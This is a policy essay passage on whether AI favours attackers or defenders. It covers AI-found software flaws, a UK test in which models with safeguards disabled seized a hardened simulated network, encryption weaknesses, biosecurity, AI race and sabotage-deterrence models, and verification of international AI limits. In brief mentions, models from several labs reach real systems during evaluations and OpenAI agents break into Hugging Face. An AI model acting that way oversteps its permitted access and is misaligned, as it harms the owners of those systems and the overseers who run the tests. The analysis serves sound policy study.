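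Defence may never gain the advantage against some kinds of attack, however quickly the defender acts. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defence. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, that is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100, so the attacker gains when both arsenals grow. They thought defensive drones might eventually fill the air around a target densely enough to reverse this, but they were far from certain. Drexler's plan to defend with superior numbers would avoid the problem only if defenders could outbuild attackers by a growing margin or an agreement limited the number of attacking weapons.

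### Ten thousand flaws to repair

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations to give defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws in important software. It committed $100 million in usage credits to this work. Anthropic's update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Progress then depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

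Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) points out that software makers had patched almost none of these flaws, and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release details. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but without any details, outsiders cannot judge how many of the 10,000 are real or why repairs are taking so long.

Part of the delay comes from checking the flaws that AI models report. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that about 30% of the flaws AI models reported in its products were false alarms, though the rate fell as it gave the models more information about its systems (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). In the code of Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms. A researcher with early access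 to Mythos, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), had been able for months to find more bugs with AI than anyone knew what to do with. The hard part was deciding which ones mattered and fixing them without breaking anything.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch found it less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Defenders benefit less from progress in building exploits than from progress in finding flaws. An exploit saves them some checking by proving that a reported flaw is real, but they still have to repair it, while an attacker with a working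 exploit has finished most of his preparation.

Restricting the model gave software makers some time to repair their products before attackers had a model as good. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. The best open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six or seven months. That is long enough to repair a web browser, which updates itself, but probably not the controls of a water treatment plant.

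### A hardened network with nobody on guard

By December, newer models could break into much better protected networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

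Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research division's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had reported only in April that a model, Mythos Preview, could complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

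The computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, could notice an intruder and cut off a machine during those 15 hours. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also noted that most organisations rely on cloud services, which the simulated company did not have. On the other hand, the models might have done even better with a larger budget or a human guiding them.

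A security team might have made a considerable difference. In September the security firm Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra on individual skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% for evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy may have been easier to attack than those targets, since organisations use "hardened" for very different levels of protection.

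OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. But AISI measured only how well the models attack, and did not measure how much a defender would have had to spend to stop them. A defender could also use the same service. At $168 a run, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year and close each route it found. However, each successful run finds only one route, and there may be others.

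### What British officials have seen

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A hospital that lets an AI system disconnect suspicious computers risks disconnecting an operating theatre, while a criminal loses little if his tools make a mistake.

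The evidence from real attacks is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that developers had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It blamed several factors, including cheap open models and illegally resold access, but said that none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

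So far, AI therefore seems to have harmed mainly organisations that neglected ordinary precautions. A small firm with old software and weak passwords used to be fairly safe because few criminals had time to bother with it. More criminals will target such firms now that an attempt costs $168 or less. After the December test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) extended the warning to all organisations.

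### Software proved correct

Drexler hopes AI can avoid the contest between finding and repairing flaws by writing software that has none. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he expects advanced models to produce programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs work correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested.

Suppose a bank requires that no account can fall below zero and that moving money between accounts never changes the total. An AI service writes the program and a proof that it meets both requirements. A small, separate program checks the proof, so the bank does not have to trust the AI service. If the proof is valid, an attacker cannot find a way to make the program break either rule. Drexler compares the result to winning or losing a game of Go, because success is unambiguous. This would give defenders the clear, quick feedback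 that machine learning needs and that they often lack.

But a thief with a customer's password can still empty her account without breaking either rule, because nobody thought to require her consent. Even a better list of requirements would not help much if she had been tricked into consenting. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Proofs about the software would not have stopped most of them, because Martin reports that they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

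Old software is another limit. In 2009, researchers proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of work. AI could make such proofs take far less work, but hospitals keep scanners for a decade or more, and the scanners' manufacturers may no longer exist. Software that has been proved correct would probably have to exchange data with unproved software for many years.

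### Weaknesses in encryption

Proofs about secure software usually assume that nobody can break the encryption it relies on. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

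In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favoured careful disclosure, but she opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

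Goldwasser's argument is persuasive if other researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, because secrecy would then mostly delay the repairs. Repairing encryption is unusually slow, since banks, phones and governments all have to switch to new methods that work with one another. Repairs also cannot protect encrypted messages that spies have already recorded, because the spies can keep their copies until they learn how to read them. If few others could find the weaknesses, keeping them secret briefly while engineers prepare replacements might be worthwhile.

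The NSA's request is hard to interpret from outside because the agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It might want secrecy so that engineers can fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them, or so that it can exploit them itself.

### Disease

Immunising people against a new virus takes a long time, even when designing the vaccine does not. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. Using AI to design the vaccine faster would have saved about two days at most. AI might save more time by improving factories or predicting which vaccines will fail, but health workers would still have to vaccinate billions of people.

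This delay is the main reason AI may favour attackers more in biology than in software. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap methods that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. One of his examples of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards against biological misuse since 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would give inexperienced people significant help with biological weapons.

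Nielsen also thinks whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends partly on existing defences, such as immunity in the population. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their idea that defence wins by covering every route of attack is useful here. Defenders cannot prepare a vaccine for every disease, but diseases have only a few ways of spreading between people. Clean indoor air and good masks block many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. Laboratories can also detect outbreaks earlier by testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material.

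Defences against biological attacks have to be in place beforehand, and most are physical. A government can use AI to design a cheaper air filter, but the design doesn't protect a school until the filter is installed. AI advice alone is not enough for attackers either, since they also need materials and practical skill. Still, a developer who releases a service for finding software flaws gives defenders something they can use that week. A service for designing viruses helps defenders much less, which strengthens the case for restricting it.

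### When the attacker is a state

Project Glasswing helped defenders because Anthropic wanted them to have its model first. A state that develops a model, or orders a company to hand one over, can give it to its own hackers first. Other countries' defenders may then learn what the model can do only when it is used against them.

States also have reasons to leave flaws unrepaired. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe mention. Telling Microsoft about them would have protected millions of ordinary users but deprived the two governments of a weapon. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days of learning of them, which could let the state use a flaw before customers have a patch. If AI helps such governments find many more flaws,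 much of the searching that looks defensive may help attackers.

Defenders in allied countries can also lose access to AI services. When the American government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best models from foreign nationals, any foreign hospital using them to check its software would have had to stop. Open models would offer only some protection.

States can also be more patient than criminals. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese operation inside American infrastructure, went undiscovered for years. Patching the flaw that let an intruder in does not remove the intruder, but AI services could help defenders search their own networks for intruders who are already inside. This may be defenders' largest gain against states, because they can examine every machine they own, and a trace on any one of them could reveal the intruder.

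### Measuring the balance

The most useful measure is the time from a flaw's discovery until customers install the patch, not just until the supplier publishes it, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Averages could mislead. If half of all hospitals install a patch within three days but a tenth take a year, a criminal willing to rob any hospital still has a year to do it. Anthropic and its partners could report how many of the flaws they found were real and how many computers still had them after 30, 90 and 365 days, without describing any flaw that remained open.

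Losses are also evidence of which side has the advantage, but they can mislead. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the offence-defence balance in war. A country may suffer no deaths because its defences are excellent, or because its neighbour could easily conquer it but has no wish to. Similarly, if losses from hacking stayed the same while companies doubled their spending on security, the balance would probably have shifted towards attackers. Analysts therefore need to know what both sides spent as well as what the victims lost.

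Tests with active defenders would give the most direct evidence about networks. AISI could repeat the Zero Energy test with an AI service helping a human security team defend the network, and give attackers and defenders equal budgets of $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000. If Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern holds, attackers should succeed more often as the budgets start to grow and less often once they are large. The simulated company would need staff trying to do their jobs throughout, because otherwise a defender could stop every attack by switching off the network without disrupting any work.

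## Whether rival states would race or accept verified limits

Even a state that expects defenders to have the advantage eventually may fear what its rivals could do before then. Drexler's services would remove much of the main danger in the familiar account of an AI race, which is that hurried developers lose control of what they build. But states would still have a reason to race, because a rival could use obedient services to plan military campaigns and design weapons. Obedience may even make racing more attractive, because a government that expects the winner to control its AI has more to gain from winning and less reason to hold back.

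### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking slightly more risk.

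Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams have chosen the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity is enough to make both teams fully safe.

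Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

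More enmity (e) always increases the danger, and more teams usually do. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. More surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' capability also increases the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader that sees a close rival lowers its safety level to stay ahead.

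This result does not necessarily count against inspections, even though they would tell rivals more about each other, because teams in the model learn about capability and have no way to make an agreement. Suppose an inspector confirmed that each state had tested its missile-defence service for six months, without revealing how good the service was. Each state could then promise to match the other's precautions without learning its capability. Structured transparency is meant to allow this kind of selective disclosure.

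### Disasters with obedient services

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a team is more likely to cause an AI disaster if it takes fewer precautions. With obedient services, the closest equivalent is careless deployment. An air force might test a targeting service for two weeks instead of a year because its rival has already deployed one, and the service might mistake an airliner for a bomber.

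Services could also make war more likely. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war by skipping the intermediate steps of escalation, which normally give governments time to stop. States may also be readier to fight if they expect to lose machines rather than soldiers.

A gap in AI capability could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The race model leaves out this danger because in the model only the winner can cause a disaster. A leader that took every precaution with its own services could still provoke an attack from a state that expected to lose the race.

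*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a fixed cost I, succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V, while failure brings retaliation that does damage D. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, the prize must exceed 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if it has one chance in ten. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains both sides in the nuclear case. The paper assumes that the winner of the AI race dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate and each side has a strong incentive to move first.

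That assumption is probably too strong for states with nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable all of a rival's warheads before the rival noticed. But a government may race merely because it fears its warheads will stop protecting it.

### The arithmetic of sharing

Drexler argues that rivals will have less reason to fight over shares if AI makes the total vastly larger. An illustration with invented numbers supports him up to a point. Suppose two equally rich states value resources logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. They can divide new gains evenly, or fight over them, in which case the winner takes 90% and the loser 10%. Fighting pays if the chance of winning is greater than

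(value of an even split − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of losing).

If two states each start with 1 unit of wealth and total wealth grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each of them 1,000. If they fight, the winner has about 1,799 and the loser about 201. Assuming a state's utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, the even split gives it 6.91, winning gives it 7.50 and losing gives it 5.30. Fighting therefore has a higher expected utility than the even split only if the state's chance of winning is above 73%.

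| Case | Chance of winning above which fighting pays |
|---|---|
| Gains equal to a tenth of present wealth | 52% |
| Thousandfold growth | 73% |
| Thousandfold growth, and the winner takes all of it | 91% |
| Any growth, for a state that cares only about its share | 50% |

Abundance therefore gives states less reason to fight, especially when losing would mean missing the growth entirely. They have even less reason if war is destructive. If fighting destroyed half of the gains from thousandfold growth, even a state certain to win would end up with about 900 units instead of 1,000. But a state that cared only about having more than its rival would still fight whenever it was more likely than not to win.

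Drexler says in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that his argument also needs the states to make a single decision about the whole expansion, rather than a series of small ones. If the growth came as ten doublings and two equal states considered fighting over the gains from one doubling, the threshold would be only 60%. But he also points out that most people care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. If leaders think the same way, the logarithmic calculation overstates the attraction of fighting.

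Governments also have a good reason to care about their share of resources, because a much richer rival can buy a much larger army. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concedes that abundance "doesn't address security", but argues that a rival's resources are a threat only if it uses them to attack. That is true, but a state with a tenth of the resources can't rely on it unless that tenth is enough to defend against a rival with the other nine-tenths. The case for sharing therefore depends on defence having the advantage over attack.

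The United States gives up some chip sales to hold China back. In November 2026 it further tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This suggests that fear matters more here than greed, and that larger shared gains would do little to reduce that fear.

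### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states that distrust each other might still slow the race by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They think a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps or loses control of the system, so the rivals will prepare to disable the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might begin by hacking a training run, then cut a data centre's cables, and threaten missile strikes only if everything else failed.

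A state that threatens sabotage would act before a rival finishes its AI project, whereas under mutual assured destruction it would retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. It suggests "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research without human researchers, as one activity that would justify sabotage.

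This red line would be hard to apply to Drexler's services. He expects services to automate research while people guide it, but a rival could hardly tell from outside whether people were still guiding it, so a state could follow his advice and still appear to have crossed the line.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will work as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. First, China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone (about 70%). China would then have to delay American development by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

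Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the article also points out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes it less likely that either would gain a decisive advantage. They reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

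Critics also doubt that states could tell when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the plan assumes. Delaney says a leading state could expand its computing and training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. AI services make this easier because their abilities can grow through many small improvements in many places. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

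Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise a harder objection. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

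Delaney says that supporters of mutual sabotage might recommend that laboratories avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see and disrupt their work. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal and misuse the laboratories' models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories did become very secure, rivals would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

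Sabotage therefore looks most useful as a way to push states towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to have that effect, and Delaney thinks a standoff could last only if each side could check that the other was complying.

### What inspectors could check

AI chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, which connect into clusters inside data centres (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025), so inspectors could count hardware at several levels. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, because detecting hidden data centres looks difficult. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip when it left the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said.

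Small errors in counting chips would matter a great deal. If a country had 2 million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 20,000 would be missing. If those were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, they would have about a quarter of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Better algorithms would also make the missing chips more dangerous. If a dangerous service needed 10,000 chips today and that number fell fivefold each year, 80 chips would be enough after three years.

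An agreement would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement that bans large-scale training but lets people keep using existing AI services. Inspectors would visit in person, and if they could not be sure what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft also allows limits on how fast chips can exchange data.

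These limits would work because ordinary training needs far more communication than ordinary use. Suppose groups of chips are training a model with a trillion parameters and have to exchange 2 terabytes of data after each update. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, one exchange takes almost four and a half hours, and 10,000 of them take about five years. The same connection can carry a 500-word answer in less than a thousandth of a second. However, a cheater could compress the data or exchange it less often. In much modern training, a model also produces answers and learns from their scores, and producing the answers looks like ordinary use.

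Limits on training would not stop a state from misusing the services it already had. To detect misuse, inspectors could require a tamper-proof record of every task and rerun a random sample inside a sealed computer. Sampling is good at catching large, repeated violations. If 1% of tasks broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But a state may need only one good war plan, and the same sample would almost always miss a single forbidden request among a million harmless ones.

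Missiles are much easier to count than AI services, because each missile takes up a silo or a launcher, and building another takes months and leaves physical evidence. Anyone with the files can copy a service onto a disk in an afternoon. If the service runs on ordinary computers, as Drexler thought many superintelligent-level services might, counting AI chips will not reveal it. Inspectors could probably verify limits more easily on the training of new frontier models, which needs many advanced chips, and on the weapons that services help to build. For example, an inspector who finds 3,000 attack drones where a treaty allows 1,000 has found a violation, whichever service designed them.

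Inspection methods would also have to keep up with advances in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI adversaries cannot defeat. It also lists methods that need research now to be ready when states want them.

A leading state might try to reassure its rivals by building limits into its own weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses systems that would refuse to strike first, and points out that they would have to distinguish an unprovoked attack from a response. Each state would also want rules that it secretly knew how to get around. A weapon that works only inside a certain area would only have to determine its location, which is much simpler. Another proposal would make a state's AI systems or weapons degrade automatically if it broke its promises, but the state could try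 to build new ones without the mechanism. Of these ideas, geographical limits fit Drexler's bounded services best, provided that inspectors can confirm that the owner has not removed them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have barely begun to discuss any of this. They held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but no others for over two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue.

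China and the United States made two written commitments on AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that the White House also announced the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement gives few details.

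Neither AI commitment limits what a country may build or lets anyone inspect it. The channel could still prevent a disaster, though. If a Chinese company's agents accidentally broke into an American power station, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could use it to warn Washington before anyone mistook the intrusion for an attack. But the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

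Officials have described broader understandings than the September text contains. China's foreign minister said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but the eight published points do not include those words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's text uses "AI" throughout. At the summit, Xi urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

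Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions no written text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls.

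Even a written promise of human involvement would be hard to verify and easy to keep in name only. If a service proposed 600 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each one, the officer would have six seconds per target. An inspector could confirm that the officer approved each target, but not that the officer had thought about it. A limit on the number of autonomous weapons would be easier to check, but neither government has published anything to suggest that they are discussing one.

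### Trials that could show whether limits would hold

The two governments could test inspections at one ordinary data centre in each country. For three months, the host would try to hide forbidden training runs, and foreign inspectors would try to find them. The inspectors would also try to learn secrets they had no right to know, to show both sides how much an inspection reveals. If the inspectors found nine hidden runs out of ten and learned nothing else, limits on training would look practical. If the host could hide half the runs, or the inspectors left with the design of a new model, a government could reasonably refuse inspections even if it wanted peace.

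Governments could test their chip registers in the same way, by secretly moving a few hundred of their own chips and seeing how long the inspectors took to notice. The incident channel needs only a drill in which each side sends an unannounced test alert at three in the morning and records how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

None of these trials would reveal whether leaders want security and wealth or want to dominate. The United States could learn something about both governments' aims by offering to sell China a limited number of better chips if inspectors could check how the buyers used them. China would gain computing power, and the United States would gain income and a view of Chinese data centres. China might refuse because it wants to rely on its own chips, so one refusal would prove little. But if both governments kept rejecting small exchanges that would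 make them richer and safer, a thousandfold increase in wealth would probably not change their minds.
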